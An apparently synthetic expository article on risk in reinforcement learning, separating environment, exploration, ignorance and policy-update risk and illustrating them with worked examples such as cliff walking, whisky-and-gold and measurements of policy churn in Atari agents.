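# Risk in reinforcement learning while the policy and value function change during training

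## How a reinforcement learning agent is trained, and what counts as risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. Engineers have used it for board games, robot control, energy storage and self-driving cars. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on (a game, a simulator, a physical machine) is called its environment. Risk in this field usually means the chance that a competent agent gets a bad result because its environment is random. Training also causes bad results, because it keeps changing how the agent behaves, and some of the changes make the agent worse even in an environment with no randomness.

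At each step, the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game or one delivery. The policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It is usually a neural network, and its parameters, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts.

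The return G is the total reward of one episode. Many algorithms discount it, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting favours quicker routes to a reward. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

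The value function is the agent's estimate of the expected return, either from a state, V(s), or from taking action a in state s, Q(s, a). Textbooks use the same term for the true expected return under a policy, but the agent doesn't have access to that value, so training relies on the estimate, which can be wrong.

### The training loop

During training, the agent acts for a while under its current policy and records the state, action, reward and next state at each step. The algorithm uses these records to correct the value function, then uses the corrected value function to change the policy so that actions with a higher estimated return become more likely. The agent then acts under the changed policy and collects new records. A long training run repeats this loop many thousands of times.

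An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never learn that another action is better. A common remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise.

The usual way to correct the value function is to compare two estimates made one step apart. Before the step, the agent expects a return of V(s). After it, the agent has received the reward r and landed in state s', so a better-informed estimate is r + γV(s'). The gap between the two is the temporal-difference error:

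δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

The algorithm then moves the old estimate a fraction η of the way towards the new one, V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ, where η is the learning rate.

Suppose V(s) = 5, the reward is 1, V(s') = 6, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. Then δ = 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4, and V(s) rises from 5 to 5.14. Now suppose V(s') is mistakenly estimated at 10 instead of 6. With the same reward and next state, δ is 5 and V(s) rises to 5.5. Because the correction relies on another estimate, which is called bootstrapping, an error in the value of one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

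Murphy works through an example small enough to check by hand, a column of five cells. The agent starts in the second cell from the top and can move up or down, and the episode ends when it reaches either end cell. Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The environment is deterministic. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and η is 1. The update rule is the action-value version of the one above, with the highest Q estimate in the next state replacing V(s').

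In the first episode the agent wanders until it reaches the bottom, and only the last move changes an estimate. The estimate for going down from the cell above the goal becomes 1. In the second episode the estimate for going down from the next cell up becomes 0.9, and in the third the estimate for going down from the starting cell becomes 0.81. From then on the highest-rated action is "down" everywhere, which is the best policy. Yet the fifth episode ends with a return of 0, because the ε-greedy rule happens to pick "up" on the first move and the agent steps into the wrong end cell.

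### DQN, PPO and where their data come from

In a value-based agent, the value function defines the policy implicitly (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), so there is no separate policy to train. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q(s, a) with a neural network and takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally acts at random.

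An actor-critic agent trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is the value function. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic estimated and less likely when it turns out worse.

A small change in the estimates can alter an ε-greedy agent's behaviour much more than that of an agent whose action probabilities vary smoothly with the estimates. Murphy tabulates two states with nearly the same estimates for their two available actions: 4.90 and 5.10 in the first, 5.05 and 4.95 in the second. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 takes the first action 5% of the time in the first state and 95% of the time in the second. Under the smooth policy, that probability rises only from 45% to 53%. So if an update moved a single state's estimates from the first pair to the second, a DQN-style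 agent would reverse its behaviour there, although each estimate had changed by only 0.15.

Algorithms also differ in which data they can learn from. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns from actions that its current policy chose. It discards records from earlier policies because they no longer reflect how the current one acts. DQN is off-policy, so it can also learn from actions that another policy chose, such as an older version of itself or a human demonstrator. It stores its records and samples from them at random during training. Because it can reuse each record many times, it needs much less interaction with the environment.

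However, when an algorithm combines off-policy data, bootstrapping and an approximate value function such as a neural network, its estimates can diverge. The classic demonstration, which Murphy retells, has seven states and two actions, and every reward is 0. The correct value of every state is therefore 0, which the value function could represent exactly with all its parameters set to zero. Temporal-difference updates on data from a different policy still make the parameters grow without bound. Because the rewards contain no noise, the divergence must come from the updates themselves.

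### Measures of risk

When one fixed policy is run for many episodes, the returns usually differ because the environment is random or the policy picks actions at random. The return G therefore has a probability distribution, and standard reinforcement learning uses only its mean. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022) explains why the mean may not be enough, using the example of a commuter who has an important early meeting. The commuter may sensibly choose a road that is slower on average but rarely has a huge delay from, say, an overturned lorry.

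Four measures recur in the literature. Variance, E[(G − E[G])²], is the oldest and simplest. It treats an unexpectedly good return as just as risky as an unexpectedly bad one, which Prashanth and Fu consider a drawback for investments. This matters less for a factory process that should stay steady, and *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) prefers a mean-variance objective in that setting because it matches what engineers already mean by process variability.

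Value at risk (VaR) at level α is a quantile: the smallest return x for which the probability of getting x or less is at least α. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the notation of Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, it is the average of VaR over all levels up to α:

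CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(G) du

The entropic risk measure takes another route and reweights the whole distribution:

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

When β is negative, exp(βG) is largest for the lowest returns, so they dominate the average and the measure is risk-averse. When β is positive, the highest returns dominate and the measure is risk-seeking. As β approaches 0, the measure approaches the mean return. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) gives the approximation E[G] + (β/2)Var(G) for small β, so a small negative β acts like a penalty on variance. The value of β is hard to interpret. It isn't obvious what β = −0.5 means for a warehouse robot, whereas "the average of the worst fifth of runs" needs no explanation. But the measure follows a step-by-step recursion much like the ordinary value function's, which makes it the easiest of the tail-focused measures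 to train on.

Two policies can look the same on one measure and different on another. Suppose policy A earns returns of 2, 9, 10, 11, 11, 11, 11, 11, 12 and 12, with a mean of 10. The worst 20% of these ten returns are the lowest two, so the 20% CVaR is (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5. Policy B earns 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10, 11 and 18. Its mean is also 10, but its 20% CVaR is (8 + 8)/2 = 8.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
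|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 20% VaR | 9 | 8 |
| 20% CVaR | 5.5 | 8 |
| Entropic risk, β = −0.5 | 6.4 | 9.1 |

B's returns are A's reflected about the mean, so A has one disaster where B has one windfall, and the two policies have the same variance. VaR ranks A above B, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about disasters. It depends on where the worst fifth of returns ends, so A's VaR would still be 9 if its worst return were −1,000. CVaR and the entropic measure both rank B higher. The mean-variance approximation of the entropic measure gives 8.05 for both policies, far from both true values, because β = −0.5 is not small for returns this spread out.

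Conventions for signs and risk levels differ between papers. Prashanth and Fu minimize costs, so bad outcomes are in the upper tail and a positive β is cautious. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) use rewards but define entropic risk as −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], so a positive β is again cautious. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) numbers CVaR levels from 0 for the mean to 1 for the worst case, so its 95% CVaR is the 5% CVaR of Marthe and colleagues.

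Risk measures normally apply to one policy. *R2L* (2025) writes the return as G^π, the return under policy π, in every criterion it lists, and Prashanth and Fu treat risk as a function of a single setting of the policy parameters θ. Granados and Pacheco say that the variability a cautious agent should avoid comes from the environment's transitions and from random rewards. But a learning agent's policy changes during training. In the training scheme that Prashanth and Fu describe, the agent collects data under its current parameters, estimates the risk from those data, and then updates the parameters, so the estimate applies to the policy before the update.

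The column of five cells is an extreme case, because every episode is identical once the agent follows "down" without exploring. The variance is 0, and VaR, CVaR and the entropic measure all equal the mean. The agent's current policy has no risk by any of these four measures, even if the next update would ruin it. Murphy lists three interacting random processes in a learning system: the states of the environment, the internal states of the agent, and the policy parameters. A risk measure for a fixed policy treats the policy parameters as constant. How many of an agent's bad returns come from changes in its policy and value function during training, and can risk measures, safe exploration methods or limits on updates reduce them?

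## Four sources of risk: environment, exploration, ignorance and policy updates

Counting the bad returns that training causes requires separating them from bad returns with other causes. Environment risk is the chance of bad returns from randomness in the environment under a fixed policy. Exploration risk comes from actions the agent tries in order to learn. Ignorance, which the literature calls epistemic uncertainty, is a lack of data about the environment, which leads the agent to act on wrong estimates. Learning risk comes from how training happens to change the policy and value estimates.

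Published lists of risk sources tend to omit learning risk. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) traces risk to randomness in the environment, a mismatch between training and test conditions, and the randomness of the policy. These correspond roughly to environment risk, ignorance and exploration risk. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) comes closer to a full list. It separates the environment's randomness from the algorithm's, which includes random exploration and the random choice of records for each update.

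### Each source acting alone

A gridworld from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) shows environment risk by itself. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, and the direct route crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at step 100. A policy that always takes this route, never explores and no longer updates reaches the goal in half of its episodes and returns −100 in the other half.

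The random wrong move in the fifth episode of Murphy's five-cell column involved only exploration risk, so setting ε to 0 would have prevented it.

An experiment by Leike and colleagues illustrates the risk from ignorance. They trained agents with two algorithms, Rainbow (an extension of DQN) and A2C (an actor-critic algorithm), to cross a lava lake by a bridge, then tested them with the bridge shifted by one cell. After a million training steps, the agents' average scores on the shifted layout were −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. The results of their moves were as predictable as in training, but the agents had no data on the new layout.

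Whether more data reduces an agent's ignorance depends on which data it can get. Another million steps on the old layout would hardly have helped, but experience of shifted bridges might have. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a general version of this point by constructing a case in which no amount of data from the deployment distribution reduces the uncertainty, yet a single observation obtained by another mechanism removes it.

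To isolate learning risk, start with an agent whose parameters are θ and draw a minibatch, a small random sample of its records. Compute one update from that sample, run the updated policy and note its return. Then go back to the same θ and repeat with a different minibatch. In the notation of Jabs and colleagues, minibatch Xᵢ produces the parameters

θᵢ' = U(θ, Xᵢ)

where U is the update rule. The returns of all these updated policies form the post-update return distribution. Jabs and colleagues switched exploration off so that the minibatch would be the source of variation in the update. In a deterministic environment with a single starting state, each deterministic updated policy has just one possible return, so any spread between them must come from the updates.

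Suppose a neural network replaced the table of estimates in Murphy's column. The estimates for different cells would share parameters, so an update computed from records of the lower cells would also shift the estimates for the starting cell. If that shift raised the estimate for "up" above the one for "down", the agent would walk into the wrong end cell in every episode until another update reversed the ranking, even though it still had records of the correct route in memory.

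During ordinary training, the sources of risk affect one another. Jabs and colleagues describe a loop in which randomness in the environment changes the data available for an update, and the updated policy then visits different states and collects different data. An experiment that isolates one source therefore doesn't show how much damage that source does in combination with the others.

### How much of the variance comes from the update

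For variance, at least, an exact formula separates what an update contributes from what remains afterwards. Let θ now stand for the policy after one random update, and G for the return of one episode under that policy. The law of total variance is

Var(G) = E[Var(G|θ)] + Var(E[G|θ])

The term E[Var(G|θ)] is the average variance within a policy, which would remain if training stopped after the update. The term Var(E[G|θ]) is the variance between the mean returns of the different policies that the update might have produced. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) derives the same law for value estimates by expanding the two terms:

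E[Var(G|θ)] = E[G²] − E[(E[G|θ])²]

Var(E[G|θ]) = E[(E[G|θ])²] − (E[G])²

When the two lines are added, E[(E[G|θ])²] cancels. What remains is E[G²] − (E[G])², which is the definition of Var(G).

Suppose 95% of updates produce a policy with a mean return of 100 and 5% produce one with a mean of 20. Within each policy, returns have a standard deviation of 5 and follow a bell curve. The variance within a policy is 5² = 25. The overall mean is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96, so the variance between policies is

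0.95 × (100 − 96)² + 0.05 × (20 − 96)² = 15.2 + 288.8 = 304

The total is 329, of which the update accounts for 92%.

| | Good policy held fixed | Policy after one random update |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 100 | 96 |
| Variance | 25 | 329 |
| 5% CVaR | about 90 | about 20 |

Someone who measured only the good policy would find a mean only slightly too high and a CVaR too high by 70.

Variance alone does not show whether the update is dangerous. If the unusual 5% of updates raised the mean return to 180 instead of lowering it to 20, the variance would still be 329, but the 5% CVaR would be about 90. The formula can also understate the effect of updates. If an update sent the agent along a route with more wind but the same average return, the formula would count the extra variance as variance within a policy, even though the update caused it.

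CVaR does not split into a sum this way. For the whole distribution, CVaR's shortfall below the mean is 96 − 20 = 76. The average shortfall within a policy is about 10, and the shortfall calculated from the policies' mean returns alone is 76, so the total would be about 86 if CVaR were additive. The noise within policies does not affect the 5% CVaR because the worst 5% of outcomes contains every return from the bad policies, lucky or unlucky, and these average 20. CVaR also depends heavily on the chosen level. The worst 10% contains equal shares of returns from bad and good policies, so the 10% CVaR is about 55.

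The same formula is common in work on uncertainty, where θ often means something else. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) draws θ from the parameter settings that remain plausible given the data. It splits the variance of the predicted return into an epistemic part and an aleatoric part, which comes from inherent randomness. The variance is all epistemic with no data and all aleatoric with unlimited data. *Risk-Sensitive Deep RL* (2020) uses the same two categories and describes risk measures as essentially measures of aleatoric uncertainty.

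Learning risk does not fit well under either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. It involves chance, but in the training procedure, and unlimited data would not remove it if every update still took a large step based on a small random sample. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that researchers already use these terms differently, so stretching either one to include policy updates would add to the confusion.

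Work on prediction models is a closer match. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) uses the law of total variance to separate uncertainty due to the particular dataset a model received (data uncertainty) from uncertainty due to random choices while training on that dataset (procedural uncertainty). *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes an experiment that measures both by training a group of networks on each of several resampled copies of a dataset. Differences within a group come from training randomness, and differences between groups reflect the data.

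Practitioners often treat disagreement among the members of a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained neural networks, as a sign of ignorance. *Position* (2025) argues that an ensemble trained on a single dataset captures only the procedural part of that ignorance, which comes from the randomness of training. If that carries over to reinforcement learning, disagreement between value networks trained on the same records may reflect this randomness more than gaps in the data. This disagreement still wouldn't measure learning risk as defined here, because networks can disagree about a value while recommending the same action.

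### Cliff walking: random actions in a deterministic world

Cliff walking, a standard textbook exercise, shows how much the source of randomness matters. The agent moves on a grid of four rows and twelve columns, with the start in the bottom left corner and the goal in the bottom right. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The shortest route goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. It takes 13 moves, for a return of −13.

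Nothing in this world is random, but an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 acts at random 10% of the time. A quarter of those actions point towards the cliff whenever the agent is next to it, which makes the chance of a fall 2.5% per decision. The edge route includes 11 such decisions, one in the starting cell and one in each of the ten cells above the cliff. The chance of falling at least once in a pass is therefore about

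1 − 0.975¹¹ ≈ 24%

Because the agent restarts after each fall, it falls about 0.32 times per episode on average, which lowers its average return by 32. A route along the top row takes 17 moves and puts the agent beside the cliff only at the start. The four extra moves and occasional falls on this route lower the average return by about 7, so the longer route is better as long as the agent keeps acting at random.

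Whether the agent learns the longer route depends on one term in its update. The rule in Murphy's column was Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ maxₐ' Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

SARSA, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994, uses the action a' that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

Take a cell above the cliff, five moves from the goal. Suppose its estimates are −5 for going right, −7 for up, −7 for left and −113 for down, which means a fall followed by a perfect second attempt. Cliff walking uses no discounting, so γ is 1. When the agent arrives from the cell to the left, Q-learning assumes that it will go right next, and the update target is −1 − 5 = −6. SARSA's target varies with the action taken, and its average is

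−1 + 0.925 × (−5) + 0.025 × (−7 − 7 − 113) = −8.8

The difference of 2.8 recurs in some form at every cell along the edge. By the time it has spread back to the start, it is larger than the penalty for a four-move detour.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), SARSA converges to the value of the ε-greedy policy, whereas Q-learning learns the value of the optimal policy. If exploration fades to zero on a suitable schedule, SARSA also converges to the optimal values. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) uses its own cliff world with ε = 0.3, where the Q-learning agent walks right above the cliff and the SARSA agent keeps its distance. On the textbook grid, the same ε would raise the chance of falling to about 58% each time the agent takes the edge route.

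Once the estimates have settled, all the Q-learning agent's falls come from exploration risk. Its estimates already account for the cliff, and its preferred actions have stopped changing. Without random actions it would never fall, and its route would be four moves shorter than SARSA's. SARSA takes a safer route because its estimates account for a random next action under the current policy, but they don't account for the learning risk that an update will change which action the agent rates highest.

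*Beyond Expectations* (2024) puts the randomness in the environment instead. With probability ε, the agent moves in a random direction, whatever action it chooses. The chance of a fall can be the same as before, but falls now count as environment risk. Q-learning would take them into account, because the agent can't prevent the random moves by choosing a different action.

The experiment in *Beyond Expectations* used settings that gave the short and long routes similar average returns. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that maximizes average return, learned a policy that fell more often than one trained to compare whole return distributions. A risk-averse objective helps here because the danger appears in the returns of a fixed policy.

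### Whisky and gold: an action that changes the later policy

In cliff walking, the agent's actions don't affect its exploration rate, but in the whisky-and-gold world of Leike and colleagues they can. Reaching the gold earns a reward of 50 and ends the episode. On the way, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for an extra 5, but this raises its exploration rate to 0.9. With four possible actions, it then takes its preferred one only about a third of the time and wanders, losing 1 per step. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

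The experiment compared two versions of Rainbow, one with the Q-learning update and one with the SARSA update. Before drinking, both explored at a fixed rate of 0.2. The Q-learning version drank the whisky and got lower returns, while the SARSA version learned to walk around it. Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could still go straight to the gold, so drinking seems to add 5 points with no later loss. SARSA values that state using the actions the agent actually takes when drunk.

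The result depends on the agent learning from one step at a time. Leike and colleagues chose this setting because, with three-step returns, the Q-learning version also quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Three-step returns include rewards from actions the agent actually took, which makes the algorithm partly on-policy.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* treats the whisky as a problem of self-modification, and researchers still use the grid. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives agents a text description that calls the whisky an "item" worth 5 and doesn't mention its effect, so the agents have to find the danger through experience.

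Whisky and gold resembles learning risk in that the agent's value estimates assume a policy it will not follow. But drinking has the same effect in every episode, and the agent can observe that it has drunk, so SARSA can learn the consequences through repetition. An ordinary update depends on which records the algorithm sampled, and the agent cannot tell from its observation that an update was bad.

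Published averages can easily hide learning risk. Leike and colleagues trained each agent with 20 random seeds, meaning 20 runs that differed only in their random numbers, and left the worst-performing quarter out of the average. They explained that this greatly reduced the variance, since A2C tends to be unstable. Dropping those runs is reasonable when comparing what algorithms can learn, but anyone estimating the risk of a training run would need them most.

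### Should a list of risks include the policy?

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is the most systematic attempt to classify risk in this field. It reviews 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and finds 178 risk factors. Its definitions concern transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and rank them by a utility the user chooses.

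A set of transitions is a domain risk if, for every transition in it, the same action in the same state could have led to a better transition outside the set. This requires a random environment. A policy risk exists when a policy allows a transition although another action in that state could have led to higher utility. An exploration risk is a set of undesirable and unexplored transitions, meaning the agent's confidence in its model of each transition's state and action is below a threshold.

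Their exploration risk is therefore closer to ignorance than to exploration risk as this section defines it. Four cases show the difference.

| Case | Source of the risk | Category in Villalobos-Arias and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wind blows a trained agent off a cliff | Environment | Domain risk |
| An agent walks into a hole it has never encountered | Ignorance | Exploration risk |
| A random action sends a trained agent off a known cliff | Exploration | Policy risk, if the policy includes its random actions |
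| An update sends an agent back into a hole it had learned to avoid | Policy update | Policy risk |

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues count only domain and exploration risks as risk factors. They leave out policy risk because it concerns the final choice of the optimal policy, matters only in the last step of reinforcement learning, and exists in every non-trivial problem. This choice is sensible for a catalogue of hazards, because almost every policy is imperfect somewhere and listing policy risk for every task would do little to distinguish the tasks.

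This account leaves out too much to be a good guide to where bad returns come from. An agent in training acts on a provisional policy from its first episode, so policy risk matters well before the last step. Every problem has policy risk, but its size varies. Jabs and colleagues compared training methods on one simulated walking task and found that the spread of returns after an update differed several-fold between them.

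An agent's data affect its behaviour only through updates, and an update can undo a habit that earlier updates established. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues say that in a deterministic environment an agent with enough experience can avoid a hole completely, and that enough knowledge eliminates exploration risks. This is true of what the agent could do with its data, but it assumes that updates will produce and preserve that behaviour.

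Their count of risk sources needs careful interpretation for the same reason. They attribute 151 of the 178 risk factors to the environment, 16 to other people or agents, and only 11 to the agent. The count excludes policy risk by definition, and it attributes a fall into a hole to the environment because the environment contains the hole. It reflects which hazards researchers wrote about, so it can't establish that agents rarely cause their own bad returns.

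Adding policy risk to the list would help, but it would not fully capture learning risk, because the definition compares actions under a single policy. Learning risk also depends on how likely training is to produce each possible next policy.

### The objection that everything is one random process

A sceptic can accept all these examples and still deny that learning risk is a separate kind of risk. The argument runs as follows.

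1. A learning rule is a fixed procedure. Given the agent's parameters, its stored records and some random numbers, it determines the next parameters.
2. The environment also follows fixed rules. Given a state and an action, the probabilities of each reward and next state do not change.
3. The environment's state and everything stored in the agent therefore form one random process with fixed rules.
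4. Environment risk is the chance of bad outcomes in a random process with fixed rules.
5. So learning risk is environment risk, in an environment large enough to contain the agent.

The first three premises hold as long as nobody changes the code during training. Researchers already enlarge the process in this way for other purposes. For example, Bayes-adaptive planning treats the agent's knowledge as part of the state. The slippery version of cliff walking also seems to support the sceptic's argument, because moving the randomness from the agent to the environment can leave every probability of a fall unchanged.

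The argument fails at premise 4, which omits the condition that the policy stays fixed. Environment risk, as defined above, is the risk that remains under that condition, but in the larger process only the learning rule is fixed and the policy changes. A broader definition of environment risk is possible, but it would also include exploration risk, because the agent's random-number generator is part of the larger process too. This would hide a difference that matters in practice, since Q-learning walks along the edge when its own random actions cause the falls but can learn to avoid the edge when the environment causes them.

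The designer can also usually control the policy updates but not the environment. An engineer who can't calm the wind can still make updates smaller, compute them from more records, test an updated policy before using it, or stop training. In the numerical example, stopping at a good policy would cut the variance from 329 to 25 and raise the 5% CVaR from about 20 to about 90, with no change to the environment. Sometimes the designer can change the environment, as when a factory fences off a hazard, or can't stop the updates, as when a robot has to adapt to wear in its own joints.

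Standard risk measures condition on the policy, as does the objective of Markowitz and colleagues. Calculated this way, CVaR for the good policy in the example is about 90. Applying CVaR to the larger process, which includes policy updates, would give the correct figure of about 20, but it would require sampling many updates from the same starting parameters and testing each resulting policy. Jabs and colleagues warn that this quickly becomes intractable when a task has many dimensions or long episodes.

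## How much the policy and value estimates change with each update

One way to measure the effect of an update is to give the network the same states before and after it and count how often the highest-rated action changes. This takes less computation than running many updated policies. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison for agents learning Atari games. One update changed the highest-rated action in roughly one state in ten.

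### How an update on one state changes the action in another

When a neural network supplies the estimates, correcting one shifts others too, as in the altered version of Murphy's column. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, approximate the shift for a small update as

ΔQ(s̄, ā) ≈ η · k · δ

Here δ is the update's temporal-difference error, η is its learning rate, and s̄ is a state outside the update. The number k is the dot product of the two estimates' gradients and measures how strongly the estimates depend on the same parameters. In a table, k is 0 for any two different entries.

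Suppose an agent in state s̄ rates going left at 10.0 and going right at 9.9. An update on a different state has δ = 2 and η = 0.1, and k is 0.2 for left and 0.8 for right. Left rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04 to 10.04, and right rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16 to 10.06. A greedy agent, which always takes its highest-rated action, now switches from left to right in s̄, even though both estimates changed by less than 2% and the update contained no information about s̄.

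Tang and Berseth use "value churn" for the shift in value estimates outside the training batch, and "policy churn" for the corresponding shift in the policy's output. Schaul and colleagues, who coined "policy churn", use it for rapid change of the greedy policy in general. They suspect that most of this change is unnecessary.

### Moving targets

An update's target can also change. In the first temporal-difference example above, V(s) was 5 and its target was 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. If a table stores each state's value separately, repeating the update brings V(s) to 6.4 and no further. If shared parameters instead raise V(s') by the same amount as V(s), the first update takes V(s) to 5.14 and V(s') to 6.14, so the target rises to 1 + 0.9 × 6.14 = 6.526. The gap between V(s) and its target shrinks only from 1.4 to 1.386.

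If nothing else corrected V(s'), V(s) would not meet its target until V(s) reached 19 and V(s') reached 20. If each update raised V(s') by more than 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as much as it raised V(s), the gap between V(s) and its target would widen and the estimates would grow without limit.

Changes to the policy also change the target used to train the value function. In many actor-critic algorithms, this target is r + γQ(s', π(s')), so it changes when the policy chooses a different action in s', even if the reward and the value function stay the same.

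The standard remedy is a target network, an older copy of the value network that supplies the targets. Schaul and colleagues studied a DoubleDQN agent, a more robust variant of DQN, that refreshed its copy every 7,500 updates. The target for a given record stays fixed between refreshes but can change abruptly at each one, so *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) still lists bootstrapping from a periodically updated target network as a source of non-stationarity. A target network also doesn't keep the agent's behaviour fixed, because DQN chooses actions using the current network, which changes with every update.

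Updating the target networks more slowly doesn't reliably improve returns. Tang and Berseth cut the update rate to a fifth in TD3, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. The average return rose from 3,069 to 3,375 on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, but fell from 4,059 to 3,170 on the two-legged Walker2d.

Another option is to hold the evaluated policy fixed. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) lets one policy keep changing as it collects data, while the value network estimates the returns of a second policy. The second policy changes only once these estimates settle, or after a maximum number of rounds. Applied to PPO, the method matched or improved performance on Atari and continuous control. It treats stable estimates as a sign of accuracy, but stable estimates can still be wrong.

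### Policy churn on Atari

Schaul and colleagues define the policy change in a state s as

W(π, π'|s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π'(a|s)|

The policy change in a state is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. For two greedy policies, it is 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise, so its average over many states, written W̄, is the share of states in which the action changed. The states came from the agent's stored records, and the current network was compared with its target network when the target network was exactly one update old.

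Across 15 games, with three runs of each, W̄ averaged about 9% per update for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network. The two agents use different optimizers, exploration schedules and batch sizes (32 records for DoubleDQN and 2,560 for R2D2), so churn of this size does not seem to depend on any one of those choices.

Few people expected such a high rate. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. The measured value is about 1, but the median answer was 1,000, and answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000.

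DoubleDQN performs about ten million updates in a training run, so at a rate of 10% of states per update, its greedy action changes about a million times in the average state. These changes are probably spread very unevenly across states. In R2D2, a policy generally differed from its version 100 updates later little more than from its version 20 updates later, and the difference levelled off at between 20% and 60% of states. This would make sense if the greedy action kept switching back and forth in the same subset of states.

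Churn also continued after learning had apparently finished. In Pong, DoubleDQN's performance levelled off at arguably optimal play, but its greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update. An actor-critic agent showed comparable churn in preliminary tests, and this churn fell to zero along with the learning rate.

### What causes churn

To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN normally on five games for 50 million frames, then changed one part of the training at a time. In a separate comparison, they replaced the learning rule with Advantage Learning, which widens the gap between the best and second-best actions by lowering the value estimates of inferior actions.

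| Change to training | Churn afterwards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Data come from a frozen policy | Still high | Shifting data are not the main cause |
| Data from a frozen policy, with observed (Monte Carlo) returns as targets | Still high | Moving targets are not the main cause |
| Only the last layer learns, so the approximation is linear | Much lower | Deep learning matters |
| Advantage Learning widens the action gaps | Substantially lower | Near-ties between actions contribute |

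Churn can occur without moving targets, though moving targets do make value learning harder. The network in the second row was fitted to actual returns on data from a fixed policy, and it switched actions at a similar rate.

Sharing parameters between states evidently does not produce churn on this scale by itself. A linear approximator also shares parameters, so the flip in the left-and-right example can happen there too, yet churn dropped dramatically with linear approximation. Actions with identical effects don't explain the churn either, since most switches were between actions that were not equivalent.

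Schaul and colleagues propose that churn requires both a non-linear network, in which each update can affect every state, and noisy updates, for instance from small batches or a high learning rate. They fitted this hypothesis to their ablations, but a test on Catch, a toy game small enough to solve exactly, also supports it. An exact method reached the optimal policy in Catch with a total policy change of 0.09, and function approximation correlated most strongly with churn among the factors they varied.

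### The chain effect

In an actor-critic agent, churn in one network can disturb the other. Tang and Berseth trace the loop through successive updates:

1. An update to the critic shifts its estimates for states outside the batch.
2. The actor learns from those shifted estimates, so its own update points in a different direction.
3. That update changes the actor's choices in further states that were not in the batch.
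4. The critic's next targets use those choices, so its next update aims at different numbers.

They call this the chain effect and argue that the two kinds of churn can accumulate and amplify each other. Their derivation shows how the errors enter the next update but doesn't establish that the errors must grow. They leave that analysis to future work.

Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of records at each update and penalizes changes in the network's output on it. For the value network, the loss becomes

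L(θ) + λ · mean[(Q_θ(s̄, ā) − Q_θ₋(s̄, ā))²]

where θ₋ are the parameters one update earlier and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar term applies to the policy. Ideally the penalty would cover the change that the coming update is about to cause, but those parameters don't exist yet, so CHAIN uses the change from the previous update instead.

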